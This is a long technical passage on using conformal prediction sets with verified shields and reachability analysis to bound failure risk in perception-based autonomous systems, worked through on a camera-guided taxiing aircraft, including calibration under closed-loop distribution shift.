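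Suppose that turning left from the far left takes the aircraft off the taxiway and is worth −1,000, while stopping is worth 21 in every position. With the set {centre, right} and α = 0.05, turning left scores 0.95 × 24 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −27.2, so the aircraft should stop. Max-min would still select the left turn, because the far left isn't in the set. The left turn would score at least 21 only if α were below 0.003, which requires at least 341 calibration images.

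The formula assumes coverage for each individual image, which no distribution-free method can guarantee with useful sets. Wang and Dobriban use the formula as a guide and calibrate for marginal coverage. Their sets led to fewer critical mistakes than max-min baselines, particularly when errors outside the set had serious consequences. Their rule is probably better for an aircraft than plain max-min, since the worst accidents are likely to begin with a miss.

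### When no action passes

The all-members rule can leave the agent with no acceptable action. With a cut-off of 25 in the first example, even the left turn fails. Max-min would still choose it, so an agent that uses max-min needs a minimum payoff below which it refuses to act. Scarbro and colleagues assume that such a system can abort or return to manual control. Coverage doesn't show that this fallback is safe, because coverage is an average over all images and the agent needs the fallback on the hardest ones.

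#### Taking another reading

A second image may resolve the doubt, but if a shadow caused it, the next frame probably contains the same shadow. The aircraft also keeps moving between frames. Repeating the reading until the set has one member can make errors much more common. Suppose that on a difficult stretch each reading independently gives the right state alone 7% of the time, a wrong state alone 3% of the time, and otherwise a larger set that includes the truth. Each set misses the true state only 3% of the time, but the agent ends up with the wrong state in 30% of cases because it stops only at single-member sets, and 3 in 10 of those are wrong.

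Discarding readings that fail a separate check also selects which readings the system uses, as in a version of the taxiing model by Păsăreanu and colleagues that marks each reading as certified or not. The calibration data should therefore go through the same retries and checks as the readings in operation. Another option is to use the whole history of readings. On the taxiing aircraft, the history-based shields in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* balanced failures and stuck states better than a shield that used only the latest reading.

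#### Falling back to a safe action

Before treating stopping as the safe action for a taxiing aircraft, the designer must show that it is safe in all 15 states, because the prediction set may have missed the true one. An aircraft already at the edge and pointing outwards may leave the taxiway while braking. Stopping where another runway crosses could be more dangerous than continuing. A model checker can determine whether the first problem can occur if the model includes braking, but the second depends on other traffic, which the 15 states don't describe.

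#### Asking a person

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses prediction sets to decide when a robot should ask for instructions. A language model lists possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave, and conformal prediction keeps the plausible ones. If one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to pick one or halt the operation. The robot completes at least a chosen share of tasks. It needed 10 to 24% less help than the methods it was compared with.

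The proof assumes that the person always answers correctly. There is also no safeguard when the set contains only one step and that step is wrong, because the robot then acts without asking. For the aircraft, asking whenever the set contains several states would be excessive, because the same action is often acceptable in all of them.

Asking people too many questions can tire them. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) limits both the rate of misses and the rate of requests for help, although there may be no setting that satisfies both limits. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates instructions for robots into logical formulas. It uses a second language model before turning to the user, and asks the user only if the two models' sets still have several members in common. This reduced the share of formulas that needed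 the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), a team of robots first tries planning in a different order and asks a person only after a fixed number of attempts.

People seem to benefit from seeing the sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets in three tasks, though not always faster. An aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second covers 20 metres while an operator thinks for four seconds, so a system that asks an operator needs a safe action to take while it waits. It also needs evidence that operators answer correctly on the images for which the network left several states possible.

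### Conformal Decision Theory

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, skip the prediction set and calibrate the decisions themselves. A single number λ controls how boldly the agent acts. After each step t, the agent observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − ℓ(t))

The designer chooses ε, the acceptable average loss, and η, which scales the adjustments. Let λ be the aircraft's permitted speed in metres per second, and let the loss be 1 if the aircraft is more than 1.5 metres from the centreline and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.2, each good step (loss 0) raises λ by 0.01 and each bad step (loss 1) lowers it by 0.19, so one bad step cancels 19 good ones.

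The method needs a safe setting, λ_safe. If λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps must be at most ε. After t steps, the average loss is then at most

ε + ( (λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K ) / t

Adding up all the updates shows that the average loss exceeds ε by the amount λ has fallen, divided by ηt. The safe setting stops λ from falling indefinitely. If the aircraft starts at 5 metres per second, with λ_safe = 1 and K = 10, the average loss is at most 0.08 after 1,000 steps and 0.053 after 10,000.

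This holds for any sequence of images, exchangeable or not. But the agent must learn its actual loss after each step, so the aircraft would need another way to measure its distance from the line. Online methods for adjusting α use much the same update.

Another version applies to exchangeable calibration data when bolder settings never reduce the loss. It picks the largest λ whose average calibration loss is at most ε − (1−ε)/n. With n = 99 and ε = 0.05, that allows four losses of 1, the same as the number of calibration scores above the threshold in the first worked example of split conformal prediction. Engineers must work out the loss each calibration run would have had at other values of λ, which usually takes a simulator.

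Calibrating decisions lets an agent ignore uncertainty that doesn't affect them. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy area among pedestrians recorded by a drone. Their planner, which calibrated decisions, took 16 to 20 seconds, while one that used prediction sets took 25 to 27. By their own comparison, their planner took about 29% less time. With the set-based planner, one wrong prediction about a distant pedestrian could enlarge the sets until no path remained, so the robot stood still and pedestrians sometimes walked into it. That planner had a collision at every setting tested, while theirs had one only at the slowest rate of adjustment.

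This was a single video, and the guarantee covers only the average. The target was to stay 2 metres from the nearest person, but even in the runs without a collision the robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone. An aircraft could meet its 5% target over a whole day with all of its bad steps occurring in one excursion from the taxiway.

A guard cannot test λ as a belief because λ is not a statement about the world, and an operator who asks why the aircraft slowed down gets only a record of past losses. A rule verifier can prove that the rules respond correctly to the belief "not at the far right", but it has no coverage level for how often that belief is true. The guarantee also applies only to one particular loss, so a property that the loss doesn't measure, such as never taxiing without clearance, needs a separate argument. A designer can still combine the two approaches by letting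 λ adjust the speed within limits that the verified rules enforce, but the proof then has to hold for every speed within those limits.

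## Combining the coverage level with a proof about the rules

A proof about the rules shows what the agent does with its beliefs, and the coverage level is how often those beliefs are true. Together they put an upper limit on the probability that the aircraft comes to harm. This limit takes a few lines to calculate for one decision, but it is harder to calculate for a whole taxi run because errors in successive images are related and small risks add up.

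### The risk of one decision

Suppose a model checker has verified that every action the rules permit for a prediction set fails with probability at most λ in each state in the set. Let m be the probability that the set does not contain the true state, so m is at most α.

1. The set contains the true state with probability 1−m, and the risk is then at most λ.
2. If the set misses the true state, the proof doesn't apply, so assume that the aircraft always fails.
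3. The total risk is therefore at most m + (1−m)λ, which equals λ + m(1−λ).
4. This grows with m, so replacing m with α gives the bound:

α + λ − αλ

With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the risk is at most 0.145. Lowering α to 0.01 reduces this bound to 0.109, while lowering λ to 0.01 instead reduces it to 0.0595. In this case, better steering or stricter rules would help more than better perception.

Assuming that every miss leads to failure is often too pessimistic, because one wrong turn in the middle of a taxiway is usually harmless. If the model checker also shows that no action in any of the 15 states has a risk above μ, the bound becomes λ + α(μ−λ), which is 0.11 when μ = 0.3.

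The meaning of the bound depends on how the engineers define λ. In the shield that Scarbro and colleagues built, λ limits the probability of failure within five steps, assuming that the agent perceives perfectly and makes the safest choices after the current action. Their intended guarantee for one decision is that, with probability at least 1−α, the chosen action has a risk of at most λ. A real agent won't perceive perfectly after that action, so a claim about a whole run should use only the risk of failure at the next step. That risk is also at most λ, because failing at the next step is one way of failing within five.

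### What the bound assumes

The bound depends on four assumptions:

- The new image and its true state are exchangeable with the calibration examples, which the aircraft's own steering can prevent.
- The model of the aircraft's motion is correct. If gusts of wind double the risk of the permitted actions from 0.1 to 0.2, the bound should be 0.24 instead of 0.145.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the action. Reflections on a wet taxiway might make the agent turn more often just when its wheels are more likely to slip, so a model based on average conditions would understate the risk. Coarse states cause similar errors, because "right" includes some positions much closer to the edge than others.
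- When the rules permit no action, the agent has a fallback with a risk of at most λ. If it instead uses a fallback in 10% of decisions and fails in 20% of those, this adds up to 0.02 to the bound.

### Checking the rules for every set

When perception reported a single state, the model checker had to consider 15 possible reports. With prediction sets, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Calculating how often the aircraft fails over time also requires tracking the true state, which gives 15 × 32,768 = 491,520 combinations, though engineers rarely need to check them all.

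The all-members rule requires checking each action only in each single state, which takes 15 × 3 = 45 checks. If every action permitted in a state has a risk of at most λ there, the same limit holds for all 32,768 sets of states. Scarbro and colleagues run these checks with PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. A table of the permitted actions for every set would grow exponentially with the number of states, so they suggest working out a set's actions only when perception reports that set.

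Rules with more complicated guards need a different shortcut. Two sets are interchangeable if every guard gives the same result for both. Suppose the guards check only whether all members are on the centreline, whether any member is at the far left and whether any is at the far right. The non-empty sets fall into five groups, because a set entirely on the centreline has no members at either edge. The model checker can treat each group as one report, as long as it considers every true state that appears in at least one set in the group.

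Using separate sets for position and heading also reduces the number of cases to 217, because there are 31 non-empty sets of positions and 7 of headings. However, the separate sets don't record which positions go with which headings.

Another option is to model only the sets that the network produced on test images. Scarbro and colleagues do this to estimate the risk over a run. They count how often each true state led to each set, and PRISM then analyses 30 steps in 0.2 to 1.5 seconds. The result is an estimate rather than a proof, because the model gives zero probability to any set that never appeared in the test. It also draws each new set without regard to earlier errors, although a real shadow can spoil several images in a row.

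### From one decision to a whole run

For an agent with perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of failure within T steps is at most

1 − (1−λ)^T

This requires a safe starting state and a shield that always permits at least one action. Multiplying is valid here because λ limits the risk in every state, whatever happened earlier. But the limit on total risk rises quickly. With λ = 0.1, it is about 96% after 30 steps, which is almost useless. Keeping it below 1% over 100 steps requires λ to be about 0.0001.

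Marginal coverage doesn't justify multiplying in the same way to conclude that all T sets contain the truth with probability at least (1−α)^T, because it is an average, and coverage can be much lower after some histories than after others. Suppose every run has 20 images, and exactly one of them, at a random point in the run, shows an intersection that makes the set miss the true state. Each image then has 95% coverage, and multiplying would give a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, that a run has no misses, but every run has one.

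In all such cases, the union bound guarantees that the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is Tα. In the example, this is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which equals the actual probability. To keep the total below δ, engineers set α = δ/T at each step. A total of 0.01 over 100 steps needs α = 0.0001 and at least 9,999 calibration examples, preferably from separate runs. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which controls systems from camera images using a learned model of their motion, divides its error allowance this way.

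Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, obtain a product, (1−α)^m, for a run with m control intervals. They calibrate the perception error separately at each point on a grid of states and cover the states in between using limits on how fast the sensor readings and the network's output can change, so coverage holds wherever the vehicle is, not just on average. They assume that the distribution of sensor noise in a given state doesn't change over time. Multiplying also requires the noise to be independent from one reading to the next, which is unrealistic for a shadow or a dirty lens.

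Even where the product is valid, it improves very little on the union bound when the total chance of a miss must be small. For a 1% chance of any miss over 100 steps, the product allows α = 0.0001005 at each step, compared with 0.0001 under the union bound.

### One score for a whole run

A much more efficient method is to calibrate on whole runs. Engineers record n runs with the true state at every step, and score each run by the highest nonconformity score that the true state received at any step. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these n run scores, with k calculated as before. In a new run, every set contains the true state exactly when the run's score doesn't exceed the threshold. If the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, this happens with probability at least 1−α.

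Errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the whole run counts as one example. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same method for errors in a system's estimated state and points out that the guarantee is still an average over runs. It holds at all sampled times simultaneously, but not separately for each state or type of run.

The table shows the minimum amount of calibration data for a 1% chance of any miss in 100 steps.

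| Method | Miscoverage level used | Minimum calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound over steps | 0.0001 | 9,999 examples |
| Product over steps, where valid | 0.0001005 | 9,950 examples |
| One score per run | 0.01 | 99 runs |

The risk of the whole run then follows from a short argument. Either some set misses the truth, which has a probability of at most δ, or the aircraft fails while all its sets are correct, which is no more likely than with perfect perception. The total risk is therefore at most

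δ + 1 − (1−λ)^T

With δ = 0.01, λ = 0.0001 and T = 100, this is just under 0.02. Scarbro and colleagues left to future work a guarantee for whole runs with imperfect perception. Run-level calibration provides one, but only if the aircraft steers the same way in the calibration runs as in operation.

Lindemann and colleagues compared the union bound with a single score per run on simulated pedestrians, whose positions a neural network predicted for the next 20 time steps. They used 596 calibration runs, a coverage target of 95% and 500 repetitions. Average coverage was 99.4% with the union bound, so the prediction regions were larger than necessary. It was 94.6% with a single score per run.

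Predictions usually become less accurate further into the future, so the last time step could determine nearly every run's score. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the error at each step by the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs. They can also choose the weight on each step's error by optimization, which gave smaller regions but took about 0.08 seconds instead of 0.0002. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) also use optimized weights in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, because they consider the union bound overly conservative.

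Engineers also need to decide what counts as one run. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calibrates on whole driving sessions because a car's planning decisions within a session depend on each other. It uses the same path-selection procedure in calibration and in operation.

This matters whenever an agent compares several predicted paths and chooses the one that looks safest, since that path may look safe only because of a prediction error. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), a paper on path planning for vehicles with trailers, notes that its guarantee doesn't hold for all candidate paths at once, so it covers the selected path only if that path is also exchangeable with the calibration paths. A shield that works on the current state avoids this problem because every action it permits is acceptable if the prediction set is correct.

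Run-level calibration can make the sets unnecessarily large for easy images, because the hardest image in each run determines the run's score. Suppose most runs cross a shadow where the network gives the true position an output of only 0.02. The threshold might then be 0.98, so any label with an output of at least 0.02 stays in the set, even in sunlight. For the bright image in the earlier worked example, the set would grow from {centre} to {left, centre, right}.

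### Carrying a set forward

The aircraft can't jump across the taxiway between two images, so earlier prediction sets can help to narrow later ones. The agent keeps a set B of the states that are still possible, starting with all 15, and updates it after each action:

1. Find every state that the aircraft could have reached from a state in B with the action it took.
2. Build the prediction set for the new image.
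3. Keep the states that are in both. These form the new B.

For example, suppose the aircraft can move at most one position sideways in a step, and B is {centre, right}. The reachable positions are left, centre, right and far right. If the new prediction set is {far left, left}, only left remains.

If B and the new prediction set both contain the true state, so does the updated B. After t images, B can exclude the true state only if at least one of the t prediction sets missed it, which has a probability of at most tα. With α = 0.01, this bound is 10% after ten images, compared with 1% for the newest set alone. Run-level calibration avoids this growth because a single α covers every set in the run. The reachable states must include the results of unintended turns. If the model omits outcomes with a combined probability of ε, each step adds ε to the bound.

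Tracking also makes a miss more harmful. If one set wrongly excludes the right-hand side of the taxiway, B may exclude the aircraft's true position for several steps, while an agent without tracking could recover at the next image. One remedy is to recalculate B at each step from only the last three images, starting from all 15 states. The probability that B is wrong is then at most 3α.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) describes a related danger in a car that infers whether the person crossing the road is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The car's safety filter ignores any possibility with a probability below 0.2, which lets the car drive less cautiously, but a wrong inference can then exclude the person's actual behaviour from the safety analysis.

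If the motion model is correct and B becomes empty, at least one of the sets used to calculate B must have been wrong. The newest set could be the wrong one, so the agent should reset B to all 15 states and use its fallback. With run-level calibration at 1%, B should become empty in at most 1% of runs. A noticeably higher rate over many runs would be evidence that the data or the aircraft's motion had changed, and engineers could detect that higher rate without knowing the true states.

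### Different error bounds for different regions

Perception errors often depend more on where a vehicle is than on how long it has been moving. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use this to calculate separate error bounds for different regions. They assume known equations of motion and a fixed controller that acts on the network's estimates. The method works as follows:

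1. Divide the possible states into M regions, and give each region i a miscoverage level αᵢ so that these levels add up to α.
2. For each calibration run, record the largest perception error that occurred while the vehicle was in region i.
3. Use conformal prediction on these scores to find an error bound ηᵢ for that region.
4. Starting from all the permitted initial states, calculate every state that the vehicle could reach at each step if the errors stay within the bounds.

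The last step is called reachability analysis. If none of the reachable states is unsafe, the vehicle is safe in every run whose errors stay within the bounds. A vehicle can leave the calculated states only if some earlier error exceeded its bound, and the probability of that happening anywhere in the run is at most α.

The method still uses a union bound, but over regions instead of time steps. For α = 0.05 and a run of 90 steps, a union bound over steps would need at least 1,799 calibration runs. With five regions at equal levels, each region needs at least 99 calibration runs that visit it.

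Geng and colleagues choose the regions and their levels with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. The algorithm gives more weight to regions that the vehicle visits often and to errors early in a run, because early errors have longer to grow. They use separate runs to choose the regions and to set the error bounds, which keeps the conformal guarantee valid.

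#### Merging branches

The calculation becomes slow when the reachable states cross a boundary between regions, or when some of them make the controller turn left and others right. The program must then follow each possibility as a separate branch, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. When there are too many, Geng and colleagues group branches whose reachable states lie close together and replace each group with one larger set that encloses it. This never removes a reachable state, so the proof is still valid, but the larger sets make safety harder to prove.

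#### The two case studies

The first test was Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. One neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images, and a second network controlled the car. The second test was a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that used laser range measurements to take a corner. Its controller was a single rule that steered 15 degrees left or right, depending on the sign of the estimated error.

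Each test had 4,000 runs, half for calibration and half for testing, with a target of 95%. The table compares the results with the smallest reachable sets to those of an earlier method that sets a different error bound for each time step. The total size is the sum of the ranges of reachable states over 90 steps for Mountain Car, and the sum of the areas over 50 steps for the racing car.

| Result | Mountain Car: by region | Mountain Car: by time step | Racing car: by region | Racing car: by time step |
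|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Verified distance from the walls | – | – | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

With seven regions, the Mountain Car sets were 21% smaller than those of the earlier method, but the calculation took more than five times as long. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than the earlier method's. For the racing car, the total area was almost the same, but the verified distance from the walls was about a centimetre greater. Coverage was also higher than necessary, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the union bound over regions. The coverage figures slightly below 95% are within the variation expected from samples of this size.

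Limiting the number of branches made a larger difference for the racing car:

| Maximum number of branches | Total area | Verified distance from the walls | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.92 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109 hours |
| 300 | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 213 hours |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 20.95 cm | 336 hours |

The car is closest to the walls just after the corner, before most of the branches appear. For a claim about hitting the walls, allowing more than 100 branches therefore added computing time without increasing the verified distance.

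On the taxiway, the 15 states could serve as the regions. For each candidate state, the agent would use a threshold calibrated on the highest score each run reached in that state. A total miss probability of 1% would require at least 1,499 calibration runs that visit each state, compared with 99 for a single threshold, but a difficult state would no longer enlarge the sets everywhere else.

#### Controllers that use the error bounds

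The survey by Lindemann and colleagues covers a wider range of systems, including controllers that use the error bounds to plan their actions. Its main control guarantees concern forecasts of surroundings that the robot doesn't influence, such as pedestrians. Camera images are different because they depend on where the robot has steered. According to the survey, the original calibration no longer applies if the controller uses the error bounds to choose its actions. One remedy it describes is to calibrate on a grid of fixed states, as Yang and colleagues do. It still describes designing controllers with guarantees from sensor to action as an open problem.

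Geng and colleagues avoid the difficulty because their controllers never receive the error bounds. They calibrate the bounds on runs from a fixed controller and then analyse the same controller. A conformal shield uses its prediction sets to choose actions, so engineers can't simply take calibration runs from an unshielded aircraft and apply the same theorem.

### Writing the assurance claim

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend writing a contract for the boundary between a neural network and the symbolic part of a system. The contract lists the conditions under which the network should work, such as sensor quality, surroundings and response time, and the properties its outputs should have, such as state-dependent conformal bounds. They also want the network to report "unknown" when the conditions don't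 hold. The contract shows engineers which assumptions they need to test, but it isn't a guarantee in itself.

The claim should also separate perception failures from rule failures. Hu argues that testing only the complete system mixes the two, so engineers may have to restrict the robot everywhere because its inferences are poor in a few places. Hu instead verified the safety filter only where inference should be reliable, and certified a substantially larger range of safe states in a driving simulation. If a proof covers only some starting states, the claim needs another term for runs that start elsewhere. Ma and colleagues calculate that term separately from their conformal bounds.

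Ordinary coverage is an average over possible calibration runs as well as new runs, so a claim about one calibrated system also needs a confidence level. With 299 independent calibration runs and the threshold set to the highest run score, a designer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of new runs will contain a miss.

The following claim uses invented figures for a run of 100 decisions. If each step has a 5% chance of an unintended turn, the claim's λ of 0.0001 is possible only if the rules keep the aircraft out of every state where one such turn causes failure.

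> We proved that, in our model of the aircraft's motion, every action the rules permit for a prediction set has a probability of at most 0.0001 of causing failure (leaving the taxiway or turning too far) at the next step, from each state in the set. The fallback meets the same limit in all 15 states. We calibrated the prediction sets on 299 independent runs. With 95% confidence over the draw of those runs, at most 1% of new runs from the same distribution will contain a prediction set that omits the true state. Combining the proof with this coverage level, we conclude with the same 95% confidence that the aircraft will fail in at most 2% of such runs. This assumes that the motion model is correct, that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the aircraft steers in operation as it did in the calibration runs, on the same taxiways, with the same camera and in the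 same range of lighting. The claim doesn't cover collisions with other traffic, and the percentages don't apply to a particular image or belief.

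## Calibrating when the agent's own actions change the data

The assurance claim for the taxiing aircraft depends on it steering in operation as it did in the calibration runs. A conformal shield makes this hard to achieve because its prediction sets limit the aircraft's actions, which affect what the camera records next. The resulting change in the data, called closed-loop shift, breaks exchangeability even if the camera, taxiway and weather stay the same.

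Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their guarantee for a single decision would follow directly if the calibration images came from the shielded aircraft. But they describe taking the first images from an unshielded aircraft that picks its actions at random. In their experiment, they recorded 5,500 images from a simulated wheeled robot placed at random points on a taxiway and used 15% of them for calibration. A shielded aircraft would probably visit the states in different proportions.

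### How steering changes coverage

Suppose one threshold applies to all states, and coverage is lower just beside the centreline than elsewhere. A shield keeps the aircraft away from the edges, so the aircraft may spend more of its time beside the centreline. The figures in the table are invented.

| Position | Coverage | Share of frames: random steering | Share of frames: shielded |
|---|---|---|---|
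| Centre, far left or far right | 98% | 75% | 40% |
| Left or right | 86% | 25% | 60% |
| Average coverage | – | 95% | 90.8% |

The network is equally good in both cases, but the miss rate almost doubles. Steering can also raise coverage. If the aircraft spent only 10% of its frames beside the line, average coverage would be 96.8%. The calibration set alone isn't enough to predict which will happen.

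Some errors also lead to more errors of the same kind. In the opening example, the network misclassified "right" as "centre", so the aircraft continued alongside the line and its camera kept recording images from the position that the network had misclassified.

### Where the aircraft is and how the images look

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* distinguishes closed-loop shift from a change in how each state looks, such as one caused by rain or a dirty lens. The probability of an image x together with a true state y has two factors:

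Pr(x, y) = Pr(y) × Pr(x | y)

Steering changes how often the aircraft is in each state, Pr(y), while rain changes how likely each image is in a given state, Pr(x | y). These changes need different remedies, and both can happen at once.

Steering can also affect the second factor if the states are coarse. "Right" covers a range of distances from the line, and two controllers may keep the aircraft in different parts of that range. A faster controller may blur the images.

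### Why separate thresholds for each state help

If only the first factor changes, label-conditional coverage solves most of the problem. Let q(y) be the share of frames that the aircraft spends in state y under some new way of steering. Average coverage is then

Σ q(y) × Pr(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ Σ q(y) × (1−α) = 1−α

The inequality holds because coverage is at least 1−α in every state, and the last step holds because the shares add up to 1. The result holds for any shares, so engineers don't need to know where the aircraft will go.

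Scarbro and colleagues had 825 calibration images, or 55 per state if the states were equally common. That would be enough for a finite threshold in each state at α = 0.05, but not at α = 0.01.

The derivation assumes that the image depends only on the current state and not on how the aircraft got there. A shadow can violate this assumption. Suppose a shadow covers 10% of the taxiway, and the sets miss the state "right" in 41% of images inside the shadow and 1% outside it. Coverage for "right" is 95% if the calibration images are spread evenly along the taxiway. In operation, the aircraft corrects its position quickly in sunlight but stays on the right for longer in the shadow, where it misreads its position. If half of its "right" frames come from the shadow, coverage for that state falls to 79%.

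Separate thresholds for shadow and sunlight within each state would reduce this problem.

### When the calibration draw affects the steering

Another gap remains even if the images depend only on the current state. The calibration images determine the thresholds, the thresholds determine the prediction sets, and the sets influence where the aircraft goes. An unlucky draw of calibration images could give one state too low a threshold and also make the aircraft spend more time in that state.

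Let D be the calibration set, c(y, D) the coverage it gives in state y, and q(y, D) the share of frames that the resulting agent spends there. Coverage for that agent is

Σ q(y, D) × c(y, D)

Label-conditional coverage guarantees that c(y, D) is at least 1−α on average over many calibration sets. It doesn't guarantee the same for the product, because both factors depend on D.

With small samples, a state's coverage can fall well below the 95% target. With 19 calibration images per state and α = 0.05, a particular state has about a 14% chance of coverage below 90%. Assuming independent draws, the chance that this happens in at least one of the 15 states is about 89%.

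The remedy is a bound for all states at once:

Pr( c(y, D) ≥ 1−α for every y ) ≥ 1−δ

By the union bound, a failure probability of δ/15 for each state is enough. For α = δ = 0.05, this requires the 1,680 images calculated earlier, or 112 per state. With 95% confidence, coverage then holds for every way of steering, including one that depends on D. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses the same kind of union bound to build intervals for the network's error rates.

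With this bound, the coverage of each step can also be multiplied over a run, because coverage is at least 1−α in whatever state the earlier actions produced. But the amount of data needed grows quickly. Keeping the chance of any miss in 100 steps to 1% would take about 851,000 independent images across the 15 states. A simulator could produce that many, but its images might differ from those of a real camera.

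### Reweighting the calibration images

Instead of protecting every state, engineers can make the calibration set resemble the new data. Ryan Tibshirani and co-authors introduced weighted conformal prediction for this purpose in 2019. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, describe and test the method. It gives each image a weight equal to the density ratio

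w(x) = (probability density of x in operation) / (probability density of x in calibration)

An image that is three times as common in operation gets a weight of 3. For each new image, the method works as follows:

1. Divide every calibration weight, and the new image's own weight, by their total.
2. Go through the calibration scores from lowest to highest, adding up their weights.
3. Use the first score at which the sum reaches 1−α as the threshold.
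4. If the sum never reaches 1−α, keep every label.

With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. If 99 calibration images each have a weight of 1 and the new image has a weight of 6, the new image has 6/105, or 5.7%, of the total weight, and the calibration images have the other 94.3%. That is less than the 95% required at α = 0.05, so the set must contain all 15 states.

The guarantee requires the correct ratio and an unchanged Pr(y | x), the probability of each state given the image. Closed-loop shift generally changes this probability. Suppose a dim image is equally typical of "centre" and "right". If random steering visits both equally often, each has a probability of 50%. If the shielded aircraft is on the centreline four times as often as on the right, the probabilities become 80% and 20%. For a fixed controller, the correct weight is therefore q(y)/p(y), where q(y)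 is the state's share of the controller's visits and p(y) is its share of the calibration images. This needs only 15 numbers, but engineers must know how often the controller will visit each state.

Ratios for whole images are much harder to estimate. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), such weights are difficult to evaluate, especially in high-dimensional spaces, and this has limited the use of conformal prediction under distribution shift.

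#### Where reweighting ends in abstention

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods at a target coverage of 95% on seven engineering data sets, including ones on the strength of concrete and the remaining life of jet engines. They tested a soft shift, in which the new data mostly overlapped the old, and a hard shift, in which the new conditions appeared rarely or never in the old data. For example, models trained on concrete up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older concrete.

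Weighted conformal prediction covered 95% of the cases it answered under the soft shift. Under the hard shift, it abstained on 85% of cases by returning an infinite interval. The other 11 methods always answered, and their average coverage fell to between 40% and 75%.

The main cause of abstention under the soft shift was a small effective sample size, which is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

If 90 of 100 calibration images have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have a weight of 9.1, the effective sample size is only about 12. Under the soft shift, the method abstained on 54% of cases in a data set with an effective size of 12, and on at most 1% in data sets with effective sizes above 120. Better estimates of the ratio wouldn't have helped. On six data sets where Lawal and colleagues knew the exact weights, using those weights raised abstention from 26% to 28%.

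For the aircraft, abstention means a set of all 15 states, which will usually trigger the fallback. This is right for a state that the calibration runs never visited, but it doesn't help the aircraft taxi. The method can also answer when it shouldn't. On old concrete, it answered only 3% of cases and covered the true value in 67% of those. When sensors age or an engine develops a new kind of fault, familiar readings can correspond to different true values, and weights based on the readings alone can't correct for this.

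### Bounding the lost coverage

Another approach accepts some loss of coverage and limits its size. Lawal and colleagues credit the general result to Rina Foygel Barber and co-authors in 2023. It uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With calibration weights wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed before looking at the data, coverage is at least

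1 − α − Σ [ wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1) ] × d(Z, Zⁱ)

Here Z is the list of calibration examples followed by the new one, Zⁱ is the same list with the new example and the i-th example swapped, and d is the total variation distance between their distributions. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds. Giving low weights to examples that differ most from the new one reduces the loss.

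A simpler bound applies if all the calibration examples come from one distribution P and the new example comes independently from another distribution Q:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q)

In the table of invented figures, the share of frames beside the line rises from 25% to 60%. If nothing else changes, the distance is 0.35, and the bound guarantees only 60% coverage, but actual coverage is 90.8%. *C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to language model training, uses a similar bound and also reports coverage well above it under severe shift.

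A limit on how much more common any state can become is often more useful. If no state's share grows by more than a factor r, the miss rate grows by at most the same factor, so coverage is at least 1−rα. In the example, r = 0.60/0.25 = 2.4, so coverage is at least 88%. Calibrating at α = 0.05/2.4 would restore the 95% guarantee but requires at least 47 images instead of 19. This assumes that r is known before the shielded aircraft runs and doesn't depend on the calibration draw.

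### Recalibrating under the new controller

Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shielded aircraft, recalibrating, and repeating, and they leave studying this to future work. However, each new threshold changes the steering again, so the images always come from the previous controller.

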